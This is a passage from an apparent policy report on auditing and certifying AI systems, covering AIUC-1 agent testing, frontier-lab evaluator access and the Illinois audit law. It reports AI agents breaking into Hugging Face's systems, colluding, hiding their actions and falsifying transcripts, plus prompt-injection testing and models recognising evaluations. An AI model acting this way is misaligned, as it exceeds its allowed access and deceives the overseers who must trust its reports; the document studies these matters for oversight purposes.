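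ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including requirements on their auditors' competence. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, also cite its requirements on impartiality. National accreditation bodies check certifiers before accrediting them. ANAB, the American body, accredited Schellman, a cybersecurity audit firm, as its first ISO 42001 certifier. Accounting firms have followed, including Aprio, according to O'Bannon (2026), in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*.

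Accreditation gives ISO 42001 a stronger check on its auditors than New York or the Digital Services Act provides, and this check developed without a law on AI. But the audited company still pays the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's independence from zero to three. Self-review gets zero, a second team under the same management gets one, and an outside organisation paid by the audited company gets two. An auditor gets three only if someone other than the audited company appoints and pays it, and it has enforceable rights of access. SOC 2 auditors and ISO 42001 certifiers would ordinarily get two.

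### An agent standard with an insurer behind it

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, is meant to test what ISO 42001 leaves out. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, launched it in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and effects on society. Each year an accredited auditor reviews evidence from the company being certified, and AIUC itself tests the agent every quarter.

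The testers try to make the agent misbehave. KPMG had one of its own agents certified, and CFO Dive reported that it went through more than 900 tests. Some were for made-up answers and others for prompt injection, in which hostile instructions hidden in a document or message take over the agent. KPMG said the tests revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities. An agent from the voice-generation company ElevenLabs faced more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The test counts don't show which agent is safer, because the two agents do different jobs and one hard test can reveal more than a hundred easy ones.

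Other holders include the coding tool Cursor and the legal AI company Harvey, according to KPMG. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, lists BDO and Grant Thornton among the other auditors. The PCAOB inspects both firms' audits of listed companies but not their AIUC-1 audits.

| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | A service company's controls | How an organisation manages AI | An AI agent's controls and behaviour |
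| Who writes the criteria | AICPA | International standards bodies | AIUC |
| Who checks the auditors | State licensing boards and other accounting firms | National accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Result | An accountant's report | A certificate | A certificate, with insurance available |

Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company being audited decides what counts as one and which agent, tools and data to submit. It also picks its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. Documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls.

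Zeltser worries more about AIUC's combination of roles, since it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

AIUC's founders reply that rating agencies did not pay when a bond failed, whereas AIUC suffers when a certified agent causes losses. The strength of this reply depends on how much AIUC would lose. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes the loss as a reduction in AIUC's commissions, and PowerToFly says the insurance runs through Lloyd's of London. If the insurers at Lloyd's pay the claims, AIUC has something at stake, but much less than they do. For example, on a policy with an annual premium of $100,000 and a 20% commission, AIUC would earn $20,000 a year. A $5 million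 claim would cost the insurers 50 years of premiums, while AIUC might lose its commission and some of its standing with them.

The insurers therefore have the stronger reason to insist on honest testing. They could hire their own experts to repeat some of it, which would be a better safeguard than AIUC's commission.

### Insurance as an incentive, and its limits

According to Fortune (2025), AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist argues that AI companies that pass the audit could get better insurance terms, just as drivers whose cars have airbags pay less for insurance. This would give AI companies a reason to adopt safer practices sooner. Kvist also thinks top-down regulation is hard to get right. ElevenLabs became the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1.

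Car insurers can set a discount for airbags because they have records of a great many crashes. Insurers of AI agents have little claims history, and past claims may be a poor guide to the losses newer agents will cause. Until they have more data, a discount for passing a test mostly reflects someone's opinion of how well the test predicts losses. Insurers also cover losses only up to the policy's limit. If a policy pays at most $5 million, the insurer has no financial reason to distinguish an agent that might cause $10 million of damage from one that might cause $1 billion.

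Some insurers would rather not cover AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. That month Brundage and colleagues urged governments to approve or reject insurers' outstanding requests for exclusions, and to require explicit cover for AI risks when they buy from frontier developers.

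Insurance exclusions for AI can help a standard spread. A company whose ordinary policy excludes AI has to buy separate cover or go without, and an insurer selling separate cover can require a certificate. If ordinary policies pay for AI losses without mentioning them, the company has less reason to get certified. AIUC therefore stands to gain from exclusions, and two of its staff are among Brundage's many co-authors on the paper. The request for clarity is still sensible, because a company that learns of an exclusion only after an accident may be unable to compensate the people it harmed.

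### Accountants enter the market

In July 2025 the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart published a joint paper on assurance over AI. The announcement, CPA Canada and AICPA's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), named PwC among the firms already taking this approach. In October 2026 the AICPA joined AIUC in offering a SOC 2 examination together with AIUC-1 certification (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

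The combination makes sense because accountants know how to test a company's controls and AIUC knows how to attack an agent. Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*), who runs the first firm to audit against AIUC-1, calls it promising but says good methods do not guarantee credible results. A favourable report may mislead customers, she argues, if the audit firm helped design the controls it is testing or agreed to leave out the main risks. Desai's firm would benefit from stricter entry requirements, but Andersen's work for Enron supports her concern about firms testing controls they helped design.

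The AICPA now has its own conflict of interest to manage, because it writes the SOC 2 criteria and also promotes a product that will probably sell better if companies find certification quick and easy.

Accountants can already use ISAE 3000, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's general standard, for such work. The large firms have applied it to online platforms, but it sets no limit on how often an agent may fail.

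Providing assurance over AI systems is different from using AI in an audit. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) describes guidance on how AI affects financial audits, whether the company uses it to prepare the accounts or the auditor uses it to check them. The two activities overlap when an auditor uses one AI system to examine another. If both systems run on the same underlying model, they may miss the same faults.

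Ghanem and Al-Bander show why adding more AI reviewers may not help. If every pair of reviewers has a correlation of ρ between their misses, n reviewers are worth only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten reviewers are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. An audit firm could therefore advertise ten AI reviews and deliver less than two independent opinions. A human who repeats an important check would probably add more.

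### Britain's plan for a profession

The British government has tried to improve private assurance without making it compulsory. Its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, published in September 2025, proposed a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who assess AI. These would be steps toward professional certification or registration. The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods.

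Setting standards for assessors before standardizing the tests is reasonable while tests are changing quickly, because a competent assessor, unlike a fixed checklist, can adapt to a new model. American accountants also had a professional institute long before they had written auditing standards. But a voluntary code doesn't stop anyone from selling poor assessments. It helps only if buyers look for the qualification and the profession expels members who break the rules.

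### Will buyers pay for rigour?

Before 1933 American companies bought audits voluntarily but got very uneven work, and the same could happen with AI certificates.

Suppose a startup can buy a quick SOC 2 report for $10,000 or a thorough one for $50,000, and hopes to win a contract that would earn it $200,000. The thorough report is worth the extra $40,000 only if it raises the chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. If the customer's purchasing department only checks that a report exists, the thorough one doesn't improve the startup's chances. A supplier using one report to bid for ten such contracts needs a gain of only two points on each, so large suppliers have more reason to pay for rigour than small ones. Desai also warns that assurance could become too expensive for smaller firms to take part.

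There is some evidence that buyers care about more than having a certificate. *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, investment research from Sacra, predicts that the Delve scandal will help established rivals such as Vanta, as Delve's customers redo their certifications and the market reconsiders cheap, fast compliance. According to KPMG, more than 250 security leaders from large companies have joined the group that helps shape AIUC-1, which they would be unlikely to do if they only wanted a certificate on file.

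But customers left Delve after a public scandal, which is little evidence of whether they could have recognised a weak report beforehand. A customer who moves to a better-known supplier also relies on its reputation, and Andersen's reputation did not protect Enron's investors. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop AI developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and public, independent analysis of audit quality. The public analysis would help buyers most, since each buyer now sees only a few confidential reports.

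Buyers are most likely to pay for rigorous audits when they would bear the loss themselves. A bank whose customer records leak through a supplier faces angry customers and regulators, so it has good reason to read the security section of an audit report closely. An employer choosing hiring software has much less reason to ask whether it wrongly rejects women, because most of that harm falls on applicants, who do not choose the software or see its audit certificate.

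## Outside assessment of the leading AI developers

Like those job applicants, most people whom a frontier model might harm did not choose the developer and cannot examine its models, so they depend on outsiders who can. In 2026 such outsiders gained much more access to the leading developers, but mostly by invitation and on terms the developers had agreed to.

### Testing by invitation

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo is one of a handful of organisations that do this work. Most evaluators could only send the model prompts and read its replies, as any customer can. They worked under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Brundage and colleagues found that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope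 and publication of assessments that used confidential information.

METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own, has done more outside assessment than most organizations. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. Evaluators can test open models like these without the developer's help, but for the most capable American models they need that help to see anything a customer can't.

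Government institutes have also depended on developers' cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. In some of these collaborations, developers shared a model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought") and internal documents. The British institute and Anthropic have also tried secure hardware that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

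Apollo argues that testing a finished model misses too much. Months before its release, a model can do damage inside the company that built it, and the risk depends partly on how well that company monitors it. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

In February and March 2026, METR tried a broader approach. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started running small operations without permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

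The companies had no right to approve this report. But each could leave the pilot at any point before approving the use of its confidential information, and METR would not have disclosed its departure. By contrast, a listed American company that loses its auditor has to tell investors.

METR also disclosed that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It explained that its work relies on good relationships with developers. The assessment therefore gave little help to readers who wanted to know which of the four companies was safest.

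### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced that METR would assess the models' behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises METR's view that investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

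The investigation METR agreed with OpenAI on 29 July was much smaller. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI set the dates the outside assessors would examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and whether the test itself had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. A customer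 deciding whether to trust OpenAI would probably most want to know about these excluded subjects.

Within those limits, the investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, and they had no direct access to its infrastructure.

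METR also tested whether the evidence was complete. An auditor can check a pump company's stock list by picking pumps off the shelf and looking for them on the list. Similarly, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. By then, OpenAI had added a much larger set of transcripts to an earlier selection of about 285, because METR had pointed out the gaps.

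At McKesson & Robbins, the conspirators wrote the records that the auditors checked. METR had a milder version of this problem because the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications METR found were obvious experiments, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones.

Three people could not read all this in six days, so they used AI agents to do most of the analysis. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the computing credits, worth about $400,000. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that the analysis used a model from the same family that took part in the attack. That model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself run about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents missed a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two datasets in another. METR did not notice them lying but was not confident that it would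 have noticed.

The credits gave METR little incentive to favor OpenAI, because METR could spend them only on the investigation. OpenAI's control over the work was a bigger problem. At METR's request, OpenAI raised the limit on the investigators' use of its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens (pieces of text) a minute. A less helpful company could have refused, and the investigation would have covered much less in the same six days.

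METR found that hundreds of agents had worked together, that some had joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their task, and that some had looked for ways to hide what they did. OpenAI could redact any confidential information before publication. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while METR's private report contained more than 100. METR also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some passages after feedback from OpenAI. METR acknowledged that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had influenced some of its decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

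A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticized OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that American air crash investigators get, and a law to compel it after serious incidents. The criticism of the investigation's scope is fair, but OpenAI provided more time and data than it had first agreed to.

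The inquiry resembled what accountants call an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, in which they report what they found on a set list of points and give no overall opinion. It was not an audit, because METR had no criteria against which to judge OpenAI. METR used to describe its own work modestly too, saying in an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything.

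### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto what they published. Anthropic gave them equipment and desks but kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

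The effect of that right became clear within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

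An earlier review for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was published more fully. Anthropic redacted nothing, although the agreement let it block publication altogether. But this review was based only on an internal report, while the later team had seen much more. Evaluators with deeper access learn more confidential information, so their reports may contain larger gaps even when their rights are stronger.

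OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge, because they get only the access OpenAI thinks each evaluation needs.

Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developer and whether anyone would notice. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. Financial auditors also ask managers to confirm important statements in writing, but they can't give a clean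 opinion if the managers refuse.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work seems closer to consulting, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

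Brundage and colleagues described the state of outside assessment in December 2025 under seven headings. A year later, conditions look clearly better under three or four of them.

| | December 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sparse, and sometimes without the evaluator's name | METR publishes its own reports and discloses important redactions |
| Access | Mostly the same as a customer's | Employee-like at Anthropic, and tailored to each project at OpenAI |
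| Rigour | Methods and effort vary widely | Still varies, with more analysis left to unreliable AI agents |
| Standardisation | Confidential, one-off contracts | More terms are public, but each contract still differs |
| Continuous monitoring | One-off snapshots | Some evaluators stay for months |
| Scope | Mostly the model | Also internal use, monitoring and companies' risk reports |
| Scale and independence | Voluntary, with few developers taking part | Still mostly voluntary and dependent on the developer's goodwill |

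### The four assurance levels

Readers could use Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels to judge how far to rely on assessments that differ so much in depth. A high level does not imply a favourable result, since a high-level audit could provide strong evidence that a developer's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Scope | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
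| AAL-1 | One system | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the system through an ordinary connection, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states |
| AAL-2 | One or more systems and the company's wider practices | Months | Some of the models' internal workings, training logs, records of decisions and staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
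| AAL-3 | The whole company | Several years | All models and relevant records, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 | The whole company, including its hardware | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor might report that it repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company had followed its rules for releasing the model.

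The main reason to make AAL-1 the baseline for all frontier developers is that evaluators can already carry out audits at that level. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report among the first examples, although METR had once been wary of the word "audit". Three of Brundage's co-authors work for METR. The group very roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so the credits for the OpenAI inquiry alone would have paid for one at the low end of that range.

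They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for companies closest to the state of the art, where a mistaken audit could do the most harm. It would cost about $1 million or more, and the extra money would help prevent what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company. For example, the auditor may test a well-behaved public chatbot while employees use a riskier model with access to more of the company's systems. Or the developer may connect the chatbot to a new tool a week after the audit, making the audit's conclusion out of date.

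Auditors can't yet provide AAL-3 or AAL-4, mainly because they can't prove that a company has shown them everything. One way to look for a hidden model is to check how the company used its computing power, since training the model would use some of it. For example, a developer with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its records account for 69 million, the other 3 million might be idle time or an undisclosed training run. The auditor would need records that the company couldn't alter and, for AAL-4, a way to check that nobody had tampered with the chips. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

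In its work at Anthropic, METR has much of the access that AAL-2 calls for. It also refuses payment, which partly meets AAL-3's condition that the money should come from someone other than the developer. But at AAL-3 an oversight body would also receive the unredacted report and could inspect the auditor's work. No such body exists for METR's assessments.

### System cards compared with company accounts

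When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a "system card" that describes the model's abilities, its risks and the tests it went through. The card resembles a set of financial accounts in that the company makes claims about itself, outsiders rely on them, and an auditor could check them against confidential evidence.

The comparison is weaker for what the card must contain. The pump company must report all its stock at a value fixed by a common rule, while an AI developer largely chooses which tests to describe and how. Company accounts also cover the whole business, including its subsidiaries, but a system card covers only one model or a small family of models. A developer can therefore publish an accurate card for its public model and say little about a more dangerous one that only its staff use. Important omissions from Enron's published accounts harmed its investors.

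Accounts also go out of date more slowly than assessments of a model. The value of a company's pumps on 31 December doesn't change afterwards, but users of a model need to know how it behaves now, and the developer may have changed its instructions, filters or tools since the assessment.

The auditor's role differs too. An investor gets a separate report with the auditor's name and opinion on it. Brundage and colleagues found that some system cards mentioned outside evaluators only in general terms or did not name them, so readers couldn't ask the evaluators what they had concluded.

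Anthropic's Risk Reports are more like company accounts because they assess the company's risks more broadly, and METR publishes separate reviews of them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This is rather like a financial auditor accepting most of a company's accounts but publicly objecting to one item. Because Anthropic set the threshold itself, METR's opinion does not show how Anthropic would fare under another developer's rules.

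### Who would oversee the auditors

Readers of METR's November assessment can't check most of its key evidence. Investors never see a financial auditor's files either, but the PCAOB's inspectors can look at them on investors' behalf.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the government giving final approval to its standards. It could hold auditors to account, for instance by withdrawing their accreditation. They hope a private body could change its methods as quickly as the industry does. Private status alone won't ensure this, since the PCAOB, also a private body, took 21 years to replace its borrowed standards on auditors' general duties.

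David Manheim and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that publishing more auditing standards can do harm, because companies and auditors end up with inconsistent rules that nobody has to follow. They want a permanent board to set the standards, keep the methods up to date, and cover the whole development process, including the stages before a product is finished. Such a board would address the problem of the first platform audits in Europe, where auditors tested the same rule in different ways. But without inspectors, it would know little about whether auditors followed its standards, as the SEC found after 1941.

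In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Merlin Stein and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in other industries and concluded that public bodies should take part directly in the most safety-critical AI tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. They cite the scale of the risks, the sensitivity of the information and the high cost of checking developers' claims. They would leave security audits, governance audits and tests that need only ordinary access to a model mostly to private firms under public supervision. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff.

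Stein and colleagues disagree with Brundage and colleagues mainly about what governments can do well. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can recruit enough experts. They also think that using private auditors would prevent any single institution from controlling all oversight of AI. Stein and colleagues' case is stronger where a leak could endanger national security, since officials can already get clearance to see sensitive material. Even Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-4 audits to need government involvement for that reason.

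The two approaches could be combined. Private evaluators could carry out most audits, a public institute could repeat a few of the most sensitive tests, and an oversight body could inspect both sets of files. Europe already has some public expertise, and Stan reports that it appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026. An inspectorate would have to start small because only a few organisations can currently do this work. It would also have trouble hiring inspectors who had not recently worked for one of those organisations or for a developer.

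### Who could pay instead

AI developers do not pay METR for its assessments, but they may well pay the larger firms entering the field. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. That averages at least $200 million a year each, far more than any estimate of the cost of one audit.

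Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report. Its own criteria rule out evaluators that own shares in the developer or depend on it financially. If part of Anthropic's $1 billion goes to Accenture, Accenture will need a lot of other income to meet those criteria. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a reason to want customers to trust the products it evaluates.

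Donations avoid this conflict. METR relies on them and discloses any conflicts of interest it can't remove. But donors can stop giving, and they may have strong views about AI that make a developer or a sceptical reader doubt the result. METR still accepts free computing credits from the companies it assesses. Buying the computing for six days' work at OpenAI would have cost its donors another $400,000.

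A government could pay for audits from taxes, which would suit the public institutes. Evaluators would then depend on politicians for their budgets and have to compete with AI companies for staff. Insurers and investors could also pay, since they lose money when a developer causes an accident. But they have little reason to care about harm beyond what they might have to pay for.

The closest equivalent to the PCAOB's funding would be a compulsory levy that each developer pays into a common fund. The oversight body would choose the auditors and pay them from this fund, so a developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor with another contract. The PCAOB's own levy pays only for the inspectors, not the auditors.

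The cost of these audits is manageable. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit could cost several million dollars a year. If ten developers each needed a $5 million audit, the total would be $50 million, about a sixth of the PCAOB's levy for 2026. A flat fee would be a heavy burden for the smallest developers, so the levy would probably have to rise with revenue or computing power.

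The greater drawback of a levy is that it gives one body a lot of power. That body might assign an auditor that lacks the right expertise, or favour firms that don't cause trouble. Politicians could also weaken it by cutting the levy, as the SEC did to the PCAOB in 2026. A developer would be reluctant to show its most valuable secrets to an auditor it had not chosen, and might reasonably ask who would compensate it for a leak.

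Developers would still control auditors' access if someone else paid for the audits. OpenAI did not pay METR for its inquiry, but it decided which dates METR could examine and what data METR received. Even an auditor with secure funding would need the developer's permission to see the evidence unless it had a legal right to do so.

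## The Illinois and California laws on AI audits

Illinois will give auditors such a right from January 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to the law firm summary *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Two months later, California passed two laws that set rules for AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

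### Who needs an audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later training. A model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train exceeds the threshold if its developer uses another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning.

Only "large" developers need an audit, meaning those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A small laboratory inside a giant technology company therefore counts as large, while an independent startup with revenue of $400 million does not, even if its model is just as capable. The startup must still publish basic facts about its model and report serious safety incidents.

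The Act covers catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by evading control, or by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. The Act therefore does not cover hiring software that wrongly rejects women.

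From 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it handles ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. A developer can change its framework but must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and met related duties, such as publishing a report on each new model.

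The framework duty and the audit duty start on the same day, and the Act does not specify what period an audit must cover. An auditor who begins in January 2028 may have little past conduct to test, and might only judge whether the company's procedures look suitable, as in a Type I SOC 2 report. California's similar 2025 law should help, because it already requires large developers to publish frameworks.

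### Access, payment and the report

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. This is much better than access by invitation. But the text mentions only materials, so an auditor who wants to interview staff or run tests on an unreleased model would have to argue that it covers these too. Anthropic's proposed law, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would give evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions.

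To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying, note-taking and the removal of materials. These precautions are sensible, but they could leave the auditor's files with little in them. PCAOB inspectors judge an audit largely by reading the auditor's files, so a future inspector of AI audits might have little evidence to judge by. The auditor could avoid this problem by keeping complete files on the developer's premises, but the Act does not require it.

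The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules prevent crude bribes, but the auditor still has a reason to please the developer, who can hire someone else next year. The Act also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that earns large consulting fees from a developer, as Andersen did from Enron, may also audit that developer.

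The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also name the people who did the work, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain their methods. The lead auditor signs to certify the results, although accountants stopped using the word "certify" in their own reports in 1931.

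The Act does not define "substantially" or "material", or specify whether an audit must provide reasonable or limited assurance. Suppose a developer promised to run 20 tests before releasing a model and ran 19. One auditor might call the missing test a material deviation, while another might not mention it. Financial auditors make similar judgements, but they at least have the Supreme Court's standard, which is based on what a reasonable investor would consider significant.

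The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow. State officials receive the redacted version, and the Act gives them no clear right to the full one. If redactions are as heavy as in METR's report on AI research at Anthropic, the attorney general will have to enforce the law using a report that lacks its best evidence.

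The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit and failing to follow one's own framework are both violations. Even the first penalty could exceed Brundage and colleagues' estimate of the cost of a basic audit, so a developer would usually save nothing by skipping it. The penalties are a much weaker deterrent to a developer tempted to hide a serious problem, since a company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in under three hours.

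Large developers must also pay the state's costs of running the Act, in shares that the state's emergency management agency calculates. Like the PCAOB, the agency therefore has funding that does not depend on the industry's goodwill. But the Act gives no one the job of licensing or inspecting the auditors.

### Each developer writes its own test

The audit criteria come mostly from the developer. The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no maximum level of risk.

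Suppose developer A promises not to release any model that raises beginners' success on a set of dangerous laboratory tasks by more than ten percentage points. Developer B promises to "consider appropriate safeguards" if its tests cause concern. Both then release models that raise success by 15 points. A's auditor must report that A broke its framework, but B's auditor can report substantial compliance because B held a meeting to consider safeguards. Someone who read only the auditors' conclusions would think B was safer.

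A could also face a fine for breaking a promise that B never made, which gives developers a reason to promise less. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that several developers already make commitments too vague to audit, such as saying they "may" ask outside experts for advice. Public frameworks limit this incentive somewhat, because journalists and customers can see which developers avoid firm promises, and a developer that weakens its framework has to explain why.

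Like the accounting disclosures that George O. May's committee favoured in 1932, the Illinois audits will probably help outsiders follow one company over time much more than they help them choose between companies. Outsiders could learn from an audit that a developer skipped a test it had promised, which they can rarely discover now.

There is a reasonable case for at first letting developers design their own risk management, while making them disclose evidence that officials can check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's 2025 law, describes a dilemma in which acting too early can entrench bad rules and waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. This approach is meant to produce the knowledge needed for better rules, but it will do so only if somebody later compares the developers' frameworks and turns the best parts into common requirements.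 The Illinois agency could do this, since it must report every year from 2029 and may recommend changes to the Act.

### Is there anything generally accepted?

SB 315 requires auditors to work in a way "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". NetChoice, a technology trade association, argued in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that no such standards exist for frontier safety. It said there was no agreed method, no licensing of auditors and no plan to create any of these, so companies faced fines for failing to do the impossible. NetChoice wanted the legislature to drop the audits or first commission a study of whether the necessary standards and auditors could exist.

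Some of its other complaints were about wording that is not in the enacted text, such as a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk. Its complaint about "meaningful human oversight" still applies, because the Act uses the phrase without defining it.

The NYU center called the argument that audits were premature "weak". The Act takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start a year later, which gives developers and auditors time to prepare, and the requirement should encourage people to develop audit methods. The center also stressed that the audit only checks whether a company kept its promises, which is much easier than judging whether a model is safe, a question on which experts still disagree. It suggested that the state agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

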